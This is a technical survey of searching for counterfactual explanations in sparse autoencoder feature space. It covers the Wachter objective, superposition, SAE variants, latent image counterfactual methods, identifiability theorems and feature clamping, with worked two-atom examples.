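# Sparse autoencoder features as a search space for counterfactual edits

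## Counterfactual explanations, activation patching and sparse autoencoders

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision. It belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning where researchers try to make models' decisions understandable to people. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from a neighbouring field, mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal state. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite that internal state as a sum of a few parts, and sometimes a person can say what each part stands for. Anyone searching for a counterfactual has to choose what to vary, and the parts that an SAE finds are attractive candidates.

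### The smallest change that alters a decision

The usual example of a counterfactual explanation is a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe a lender that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have agreed at £45,000. The explanation gives a fact on which the decision depended and leaves out the inside of the lender's model. The applicant can act on that fact, or dispute it, without knowing how the model works. Lemaire, Guyomard and colleagues (2023), in *Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge*, define a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input's values that moves the prediction to a given outcome. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) distinguishes the counterfactual, which is the changed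 input, from the explanation, which is the sentence that reports the change.

Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the model, $u$ the factual input (the one whose outcome needs explaining) and $y'$ the outcome wanted instead. Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and look for the input $u'$ that solves

$$\min_{u'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(u') - y'\big)^2 + d(u, u')$$

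The first term is zero when the model returns the target. The second is a distance that keeps $u'$ close to $u$. In practice, one solves for $u'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is near enough to the target. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, so one decision may have several counterfactuals.

The choice of $d$ affects how many variables a counterfactual changes. Squared Euclidean distance favours many small changes spread over all the variables. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum of absolute differences (the L1 distance), with each difference divided by a measure of how much that variable varies in the data, because an L1 term tends to leave most variables unchanged. Short lists of changes are easier to read and act on. For images, where a list of changed pixels would be of little use, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual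 Explainers* (2025) defines sparseness by how few things change in an interpretable latent space, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual should ideally modify one concept.

A counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original input. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race, which the data code as 0 or 1. With plain Euclidean distance, the search returned students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, then keeping the closer solution. There is no equally easy fix for images. A change too faint for a person to notice can flip an image classifier's output, and Wachter and colleagues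 suggest informally that this happens because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images.

This is a large part of the appeal of latent counterfactual methods, which search in a learned representation instead of in pixels, words or table columns. These methods depend on assumptions about the coordinates of that representation.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

For a given input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called its activation vector, or activation. A language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. The best-studied activations are those of the residual stream, a running sum of the contributions of the layers so far. Later layers compute from these vectors, so an experimenter can change one, run the rest of the model, and observe the output. The edited vector is called a counterfactual activation.

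The edit can use the vector's entries, its neurons, as coordinates without extra work, but neurons tend to mix concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, so turning it up or down has no single meaning. The residual stream has a more basic problem, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain with word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the weights that follow gives the same model with completely different axes, so nothing singles out the original axes as the meaningful ones.

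The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, meaning that a network represents more properties of its input than its activation has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, properties that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own neuron. They can still each have their own direction, because although an $n$-dimensional space has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, in which the presence of one property makes others with nearby directions look slightly present too. If most properties are absent from most inputs, interference is rare and the benefit of representing more properties outweighs it.

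Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks that had to store five properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks were trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. Still, the results suggest looking for a real activation to be a sum of a few directions from a set much larger than the number of dimensions.

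### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the factual input "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and the contrast input "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the contrast input and stores a chosen activation, then runs it on the factual input with the stored activation in place of the original. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends measuring the shift by the difference between the two answers' logits (the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities), rescaled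 so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully reproduced the logit difference of the run it came from. What a patch can reveal depends on the pair of inputs. The Louvre sentence changes the landmark but keeps the language, so it cannot locate the parts of the model that detect English, whereas an Italian sentence about the Colosseum could. Patching takes its replacement values from a real input, while the optimiser in a counterfactual search can produce new ones. An experimenter can patch a whole layer's output, a neuron, or one feature of an SAE.

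### Sparse autoencoders

Recovering a large stock of directions from examples of their sums is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to language models by training SAEs on their activations. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes

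$$c = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $c$ belongs to one learned unit, a feature, and the number $c_k$ is the coefficient of feature $k$ on this input. The decoder then adds the features up again. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write out the whole decomposition, including what the sum misses:

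$$x = \sum_k c_k v_k + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_k$ is the atom of feature $k$, a fixed direction in activation space; $b$ is a constant vector; and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the right-hand side without $\varepsilon$, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, S(c)$$

over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises sums with too many active features, and in the original design $S(c)$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients. The atoms usually have length 1. Without some such rule the SAE could halve a coefficient, double its atom and so lower the penalty with no change to the sum.

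The dictionaries are big. Marks and colleagues used 64 features per dimension, or 32,768 features for the 512-dimensional residual stream of the small model Pythia-70M. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, has about 65,000 features for each 4,096-dimensional activation of Qwen3-8B, with 50 or 100 active at a time.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that an L1 penalty pulls every positive coefficient towards zero. This side effect matters to anyone who reads coefficients as quantities. In the simplest case, the activation is exactly $a$ times a single unit-length atom. The SAE then minimises $(a - c)^2 + \alpha c$, and the best choice is $c = a - \alpha/2$, so the coefficient is too small by $\alpha/2$ even though the atom has exactly the right direction.

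Most of the variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE, the original kind, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest to the L1 penalty.
- A TopK SAE, the kind that Gao and colleagues trained, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients on each input and needs no penalty; Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit across a batch, so that some inputs can use more features than others.
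- A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each feature its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features, not their size.
- A Matryoshka SAE, the work of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, contains nested dictionaries that must each rebuild the activation without help from the larger ones, which pushes general features into the small dictionaries and specific ones into the large.

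JumpReLU is a common choice for open releases. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its Qwen3 SAEs, following Gemma Scope, an earlier collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

There is fairly strong evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had language models write explanations of features, then tested whether the explanations predicted when each feature fires. Features were much more interpretable than neurons, even when only the most active neurons were counted.

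The evidence that it takes fewer SAE features than neurons to explain a model's behavior has weakened. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They found that fewer than 100 nodes (features, plus some error terms) accounted for most of its performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but used the hidden neurons of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately) instead of the MLP's output, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect scores, comparable to SAE features.

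That result concerns how few units carry a behaviour on short template sentences. It does not show that each of those neurons has a single meaning, and it provides no replacement axes for the residual stream. Neurons do have the clear advantage of leaving no error term $\varepsilon$. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 12–24% for a set of released Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

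### A two-atom example

A case small enough to check by hand has a two-dimensional activation, two features and $b = 0$. The atoms are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1. The coefficients on the factual input are $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction error is $\varepsilon = (0, 0.1)$. The activation is therefore

$$x = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.1) = (2.6,\ 0.9)$$

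A linear classifier with weights $w = (1, -1)$ gives this activation the score $w \cdot x = 2.6 - 0.9 = 1.7$. A positive score means class A, so the decision is A. Because the classifier is linear, the score splits into one contribution per part: $+2$ from the first feature, $-0.2$ from the second and $-0.1$ from the error.

The atoms are not perpendicular (their dot product is 0.6), so projecting $x$ onto each atom also picks up part of the other. The projections are therefore 2.6 and 2.28, not 2 and 1, and an encoder has to correct for this interference. The error in this example is added by hand to represent what a sparse dictionary leaves out of a real activation, because two atoms that point in different directions can rebuild any point of the plane exactly, here with coefficients 1.925 and 1.125.

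### The coefficients as a search space

With these pieces the objective of Wachter and colleagues carries over almost unchanged. Let $g$ be the part of the model that runs from the activation to the output. Instead of a new input, the search looks for new coefficients $c'$:

$$\min_{c'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\Big(g\big(\textstyle\sum_k c'_k v_k + b + \varepsilon\big) - y'\Big)^2 + d(c, c')$$

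An L1 distance for $d$ would favour changing only a few features, and if each feature matched a concept, the list of changes would already be close to an explanation in words. But the SAE training loss favours accurate reconstructions that use few features, and doesn't measure how the model responds when one coefficient changes and the others stay fixed. Can the coefficients still serve as coordinates for a counterfactual search?

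## What latent counterfactual methods require of their coordinates

Researchers spent years searching for counterfactuals in other learned representations, mostly of images, before anyone searched over SAE features. Those methods work only if their coordinates have certain properties, and their failures show what goes wrong when one is missing.

### Why the search left pixel space

On pixels, the objective of Wachter and colleagues tends to find the imperceptibly altered images that flip a classifier, known as adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make one, moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\eta$ in whichever direction favours the target:

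$$u' = u - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_u L(f(u), y')\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the output is from the target $y'$. A linear classifier shows why this works so well. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and every weight of the classifier is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 256, shifts the score by 7.9 if all the changes move it in the same direction. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel and shift it by about 0.02.

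In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) distinguish validity (the prediction changes), proximity (the change is small) and plausibility (the result looks like real data). An adversarial example is valid and close to the original, so an objective with only those two terms doesn't exclude it. Training classifiers to resist such changes helps, but often makes them much less accurate. Most researchers instead limit the possible edits with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images.

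### Three ways to search a latent space

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, built their method, DiVE, on a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder of a VAE compresses an image into a latent vector $z$, and a decoder $G$ rebuilds the image from it. A penalty during training keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates. DiVE uses a variant called β-TCVAE, which puts extra weight on the total correlation,

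$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\ \Big\|\ \prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The total correlation is zero exactly when the coordinates are statistically independent. The hope is that each independent coordinate will then match one concept, such as hair colour.

With the VAE frozen, DiVE looks for a shift $\delta$ that makes the classifier give the decoded image $G(z+\delta)$ the target class. Gradient descent minimises the classification error plus a proximity term:

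$$\|u - G(z+\delta)\|_1 + \gamma\,\|\delta\|_1$$

The second part favours shifts in few coordinates. DiVE searches for several shifts at once and penalises those that point in similar directions. Some versions also freeze the coordinates that most influence the classifier, because otherwise the method tends to explain a smile classifier by making the smile bigger.

On a classifier of "young" faces, DiVE changed 4.8 facial attributes per explanation on average, compared with 6.9 for an older method with the same network architecture. DiVE's disentanglement penalty explains little of this difference. When Rodríguez and colleagues also used a β-TCVAE in the older method, its average fell only to 6.7, although its share of non-trivial explanations rose from 19% to 35%.

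StylEx, from *Explaining in Style* (2021), uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Its generator, StyleGAN2, has a layer of "style coordinates" that often each control a single visual attribute. StylEx adds an encoder so that it can edit real photographs, and it uses the classifier during training. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and a loss term penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and rebuilt images.

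A procedure called AttFind then ranks the style coordinates. It shifts each one up and down on many images, measures how the classifier's score for the target class changes, and selects the coordinate with the largest average effect. It sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the process on the rest. To explain one image, StylEx can add coordinates one at a time until the class flips. For a classifier of perceived age, changing ten coordinates flipped 94% of images. In a user study, every participant who described the top coordinate for this classifier used the word "glasses". For a classifier of cats and dogs, which differ in many ways, ten coordinates flipped only 25% of images.

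The third design needs no ranking. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and a diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder that summarises the image's content in a short code, here 512 numbers. A separate noise code holds the remaining detail. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, trained one on unlabelled medical images and then fitted a linear classifier to the codes of labelled ones. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane with normal vector $n$ and offset $t$. To get a counterfactual, they reflect the code across it:

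$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{n\cdot z + t}{\|n\|}\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The decoder turns $z'$ and the original noise code into an image. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, extended the idea to external black-box image classifiers. They used a single image to find directions that flip a classifier's decisions across an entire dataset. Both methods require the direction of the edit to be meaningful, but not the individual coordinates.

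### What the designs have in common

All these methods need a latent space that can represent every difference relevant to the decision, because a search can't find a difference that the space doesn't represent. *Explaining in Style* reports a test of StylEx on retinal photographs with signs of diabetic eye disease. When the GAN was trained without the classifier, it generated only healthy-looking retinas, and StylEx flipped none of the classifier's decisions. When the classifier was included in training, StylEx flipped all of them. Atad and colleagues saw a similar failure when they encoded spine scans with StyleGAN2. The reconstructed vertebrae looked much like the originals, but the fracture was mostly gone.

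A coordinate or direction should also match one concept. When Atad and colleagues pushed a vertebra far in the "healthy" direction, a lung appeared in the picture. They concluded that the edit had in effect moved the vertebra up the spine, where fractures are less common. In another case, the neighbouring vertebra changed with the severity of the fracture while the central one stayed the same. Such pictures can expose a bias in the classifier, but because a single direction changes both the fracture and the position, a radiologist cannot use them to work out how much the decision depended on each.

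Even when each coordinate matches a concept, the coordinates may not change independently. In *FASTER-CE*, Sharma, Henderson and colleagues (2022) fitted one latent direction to each column of a data table, made the directions perpendicular, and moved along one of them. The decoded row could still differ in several columns, because the autoencoder had learned which values go together. They then reset the other columns, which can make the row less realistic, and checked whether the decision still differed from the original. Without such a check, an explanation may credit one concept with the effect of another that changed with it.

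Edited points also have to stay where real data lie. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that gradient search in the latent space of an ordinary image autoencoder produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes, so compression alone is not enough. Adding a diffusion model gave more meaningful edits. But *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* notes that classifiers also behave erratically on realistic images, so a plausible counterfactual can still exploit a quirk of the model. It proposes searching on a smoothed copy of the classifier and preferring one clear change in a meaningful coordinate to a mixture of faint changes, even if the mixture is closer to the original.

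Finally, the method has to turn the edit back into something a person can inspect. DiVE did this poorly. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiVE's smile edits had a Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far a set of images is from real ones, of 107, against 2.2 for CLEAR's own latent method. The paper also notes that passing an image through a VAE can alter regions that the edit should leave alone, so CLEAR copies the original pixels back outside the edited region. Inspection is harder with an SAE because its decoder returns an activation, so a person can judge the edit only from the model's later output and whatever label someone has given the feature.

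### The rotation argument

DiVE assumes that statistically independent coordinates will match concepts. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that independence does not guarantee this match.

Suppose two independent standard normal variables generate pictures of faces, with $z_1$ setting the hair colour and $z_2$ the smile. Their joint density depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation. Rotating by 45° gives

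$$\tilde z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \tilde z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

These are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. But changing $\tilde z_1$ alone changes both the hair and the smile. A method that uses only pictures therefore cannot identify the right pair of coordinates, however many pictures it uses.

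The theorem extends this to any latent distribution that has a density and independent coordinates, in two or more dimensions. Let $T$ convert each coordinate separately into a standard normal one, and let $A$ be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. Then

$$f = T^{-1} \circ A \circ T$$

leaves the distribution of $z$ unchanged, while every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. There are infinitely many such matrices, and so infinitely many rival coordinate systems.

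This rules out a method that works for all data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right coordinates anyway. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, most of them synthetic, using six methods, including the β-TCVAE that DiVE uses. Method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that $z$ is not identifiable in general and that DiVE needs a properly disentangled representation.

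### Sparsity as a tie-breaker

An SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few fixed atoms. Suppose there are two coefficients, each non-zero on 10% of inputs, independently. Almost all the points lie at the origin or on one of the axes, forming a cross that changes under rotation. A 45° rotation turns the code $(2, 0)$ into $(\sqrt 2, \sqrt 2)$, which has two active coordinates instead of one, and raises the average number of active coordinates from 0.2 to 0.38. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the original axes. The impossibility theorem does not apply here, because a coefficient that is often exactly zero has no density. But the penalty favours the network's own concepts only if they really are sparse and linear.

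This cross has as many atoms as dimensions. With more atoms the tie can come back. Take the atoms $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier example and add a third, $v_3 = (0, 1)$. Then

$$(2.6,\ 0.8) = 2\,v_1 + 1\,v_2 = 2.6\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_3$$

Both codes are exact and use two features. Feature 2 is active only in the first, so a counterfactual can switch it off only under that code. The L1 penalty is lower for the first code (a total of 3 against 3.4), but the loss of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ is the same for both.

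*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition that rules this out when the dictionary is known. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different codes with at most $m$ active features each. Subtracting one such code from the other would leave at most $2m$ non-zero coefficients whose weighted atoms add up to zero, so those atoms would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark being greater than $2m$. In the example the spark is 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single active feature.

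Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so theorists often use the restricted isometry property instead. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix $V$, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\|c\|^2 \le \|Vc\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|c\|^2$$

for every code $c$ with few active features, where $\delta$ is now a small constant. Roughly, any small group of atoms must be close to perpendicular.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder can be replaced by another that uses the same atoms and reconstructs within the same error tolerance, but activates different features on some inputs. It also proves that the codes are nearly unique if the isometry property holds for the combinations of features that occur in the data, and if those combinations are varied enough that no two features always occur together.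 The paper's modified TopK SAE was more stable between runs and had lower reconstruction error. Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, though, since two runs can learn the same features without those features matching any concept.

### Where real activations may break the conditions

Theorems about recovering the true features need stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that all features are independent and follow the same distribution. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) summarises a result by Cui and colleagues that requires extreme sparsity and feature directions whose dot products are never positive. The dot-product condition is very restrictive, because an $n$-dimensional space can contain at most $2n$ such directions. For Qwen3-8B the limit is 8,192, about an eighth of the size of its Qwen-Scope dictionaries.

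Independence is doubtful too, since concepts in real text and images are often correlated. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. A sparsity penalty can even favour merging them. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ always appear with coefficient 1 each, their sum is $(1.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1.79. Using a single atom in that direction gives an L1 penalty of 1.79, compared with 2 for two separate atoms. Separating concepts matters most for counterfactuals when the concepts are correlated, for instance when someone suspects that a smile classifier uses gender.

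Another possible violation is curvature. An atom is a straight line, but a network might place the hours of the day on a circle. According to Nelson and colleagues, an SAE covers a curved surface with flat patches, each made of a few atoms. Going from three o'clock to nine would then require switching several features off and others on, and raising one coefficient would push the activation off the circle. It is unclear how common such shapes are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a circle can also come from correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer. It also notes that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when its assumptions are false, so a low reconstruction error does not confirm them.

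### Using pairs of inputs

One way to get the missing information is to compare inputs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on the difference between the activations of two texts. One of their pairs is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change, two stay the same, and nobody has to label which. If the model represents concepts linearly, everything the texts share cancels out:

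$$\tilde x - x = A_V\,\delta_V$$

Here $V$ is the set of concepts that vary within pairs, $\delta_V$ contains the changes in those concepts, and the columns of $A_V$ are their directions. The autoencoder has to rebuild each difference from a few coordinates.

The first step of the proof shows that perfect reconstruction determines the changes up to an invertible matrix, which still allows mixing of the kind seen in the rotation argument. The second step shows that any mixing raises the average number of non-zero coordinates, so a tight enough limit on that average rules out mixing and leaves only the order and scale of the coordinates undetermined. The directions in $A_V$ must be linearly independent, so there can be no more varying concepts than dimensions. For each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must together change all the others. Concepts can therefore be correlated, as long as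 no two always change together. On several language datasets, the method often steered single concepts better than ordinary SAEs did.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses the model's behaviour as the extra information. The method groups inputs by the model's response and assumes that, for each concept, two of the groups differ only in that concept. In the main example, a language model reads a biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary, and gender affects the answer only for middle-income occupations. On synthetic data with two linearly mixed concepts, a plain autoencoder scored 0.30 for disentanglement and the paper's method scored 1.0. Both scored 1.0 for retaining information about the concepts, so the autoencoder had kept the information but had not separated the concepts onto their own axes. These synthetic tests involved only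 two or three concepts.

The price of such guarantees is scope. Both methods recover only the concepts that vary across the chosen pairs or groups, whereas an ordinary SAE trains on whatever activations the model produces. It has no pairs to learn from, only a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and these cover the requirements unevenly:

| Requirement | What the SAE's training loss enforces | What it leaves open |
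|---|---|---|
| Every relevant difference is representable | Low squared error, averaged over many activations | A small difference that decides the output can remain in $\varepsilon$ |
| One coordinate matches one concept | Few active features per input | Correlated concepts can share an atom, and one concept can spread over several features |
| Coordinates can change independently | Nothing directly | Atoms overlap, coefficients are correlated, and the loss ignores the model's response to an edit |
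| Edited points stay where real data lie | Accurate reconstruction of activations that occur | Training never tests edited combinations of coefficients |
| A person can inspect the edit | A decoder from coefficients to activations | No decoder from activations to text or images, and no labels for features |

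## Setting a feature to a chosen value

The simplest way to find out what a feature does is to clamp it, which means setting its coefficient to a chosen value, leaving the other coefficients alone, and running the rest of the model. Experimenters use two formulas for clamping, which produce different activations. They also have to choose the value, the tokens or image regions, and the layer, and each choice changes which counterfactual question they are asking.

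### Two formulas for the same edit

Let $c'$ be the list of coefficients after the edit, identical to $c$ except at feature $k$. One formula decodes the changed list:

$$x'_{\text{dec}} = \sum_j c'_j v_j + b$$

The other starts from the original activation and adds only the change:

$$x'_{\text{add}} = x + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

Since $x$ is the SAE's sum plus its error, $x'_{\text{add}} = x'_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$. Adding keeps the reconstruction error and decoding throws it away.

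In the two-atom example, the activation $(2.6,\ 0.9)$ scores 1.7 (its first entry minus its second), which means class A. Setting feature 1 to 0 by adding the change gives

$$x'_{\text{add}} = (2.6,\ 0.9) - 2\,(1,\ 0) = (0.6,\ 0.9)$$

with a score of −0.3. Decoding gives $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and a score of −0.2. Both edits flip the decision to B. But if the experimenter sets feature 1 to 0.25 instead, adding gives −0.05 (class B) and decoding gives 0.05 (class A). The decision flips below 0.3 under one formula and below 0.2 under the other, so a search for the smallest sufficient change would return different answers.

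Decoding also alters the activation when no coefficient has been edited. Here the unchanged coefficients decode to $(2.6,\ 0.8)$, and the score rises from 1.7 to 1.8. Errors in real SAEs are much larger. For the Gemma Scope SAEs whose errors make up 12–24% of the variance, decoding an unedited code moves a typical activation by about 35–49% of its usual distance from the mean (the square root of the variance share). Anyone who decodes should therefore compare the edited run with a decoded but unedited one. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) instead adds only the decoded change to the original activation, so that SAE errors don't mix with the effect of the edit. However, this leaves in place any part of the concept that sits in $\varepsilon$.

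Both formulas leave a component of 0.6 along $v_1$, because the atom of feature 2 overlaps with that direction. A later layer that reads along $v_1$ would still receive 0.6. Bringing that component to zero would require a coefficient of −0.6 for feature 1, which a ReLU encoder can never output, and would cancel part of what feature 2 contributes. Turning feature 1 off is therefore the same edit as removing the activation's component along $v_1$ only when the other active atoms add nothing in that direction.

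### Which value

Each value describes a different alternative to the factual input:

| Chosen value | Alternative it describes | Do real inputs produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is absent | Yes, on most inputs |
| Mean over all inputs | The feature is at its average level | Often not |
| Mean over inputs where it is active | An ordinary case of the feature | Roughly, yes |
| Largest value observed | The strongest case in the sample | Yes, but rarely |
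| A multiple of the largest value | A case stronger than any observed | No |
| A negative value | Less than absent | No, with the usual encoders |

The mean is a poor choice for a sparse feature. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs and averages 5 when active, its overall mean is 0.05, which a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 1 would never output. The largest observed value has the weakness of depending on the sample, since a bigger dataset usually contains a more extreme value.

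A value from the normal range can still give an unnatural activation, since it may never occur together with the other coefficients. Very large values make this much worse. Suppose feature 1's coefficient never exceeds 4 on any input, and the experimenter clamps it to 40, ten times that maximum. The example activation becomes $(40.6,\ 0.9)$. Most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. The edit reduces the second entry from 33% of the activation's length to 2%, which nearly erases everything the activation carried besides feature 1.

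Some researchers tie the value to the context, because the same number can be a large change on one token and a small one on another. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, set the feature to a multiple of the largest coefficient currently active. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, add a multiple of the activation's length. Gu and colleagues multiply the existing coefficient:

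$$c'_k = \alpha \max_j c_j, \qquad c'_k = c_k + \alpha\,\|x\|, \qquad c'_k = \gamma\, c_k$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, the first rule always makes the chosen feature the strongest one. The third rule can weaken, remove or amplify an active feature but can't switch on an inactive one, because any multiple of zero is zero. It therefore can't be used to test the effect of adding a feature that was absent.

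A feature's value can also come from a second, real input instead of being invented. This method, called feature-level patching, has its own problems.

### Which tokens, regions and layers

Clamping a feature at one token tests what would have happened if that word had carried the feature, and clamping it at every token tests the same for the whole passage. Later tokens in a language model can copy information from earlier ones, so an edit at one position that is meant to remove something may fail simply because other positions hold copies.

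A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes an activation for each, so an experimenter can choose which patches to edit. When an experimenter suppresses a "sand" feature in all the patches of a beach scene, a segmentation model built on the image encoder DINOv2 relabels the sandy patches as earth or water and leaves the other regions nearly unchanged. Editing every patch was safe in this case because the feature had little effect outside the sand. If a feature is weakly active in many places, editing every patch would also change the background.

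If an experimenter clamps a feature in only one layer, later layers may rebuild the concept from positions that the edit did not touch. Editing several layers prevents some of this, but additions to the residual stream accumulate. Adding $2v_1$ at each of three layers adds $6v_1$ by the third, unless the layers in between remove some of it. Clamping to a fixed value at each layer avoids this accumulation, since each edit corrects only the difference that remains. But each layer usually has its own SAE, so the experimenter has to decide which features in the different dictionaries count as the same one.

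### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports the best-known use of clamping. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic had in production at the time. One feature in the largest SAE responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers clamped this feature to ten times its largest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge.

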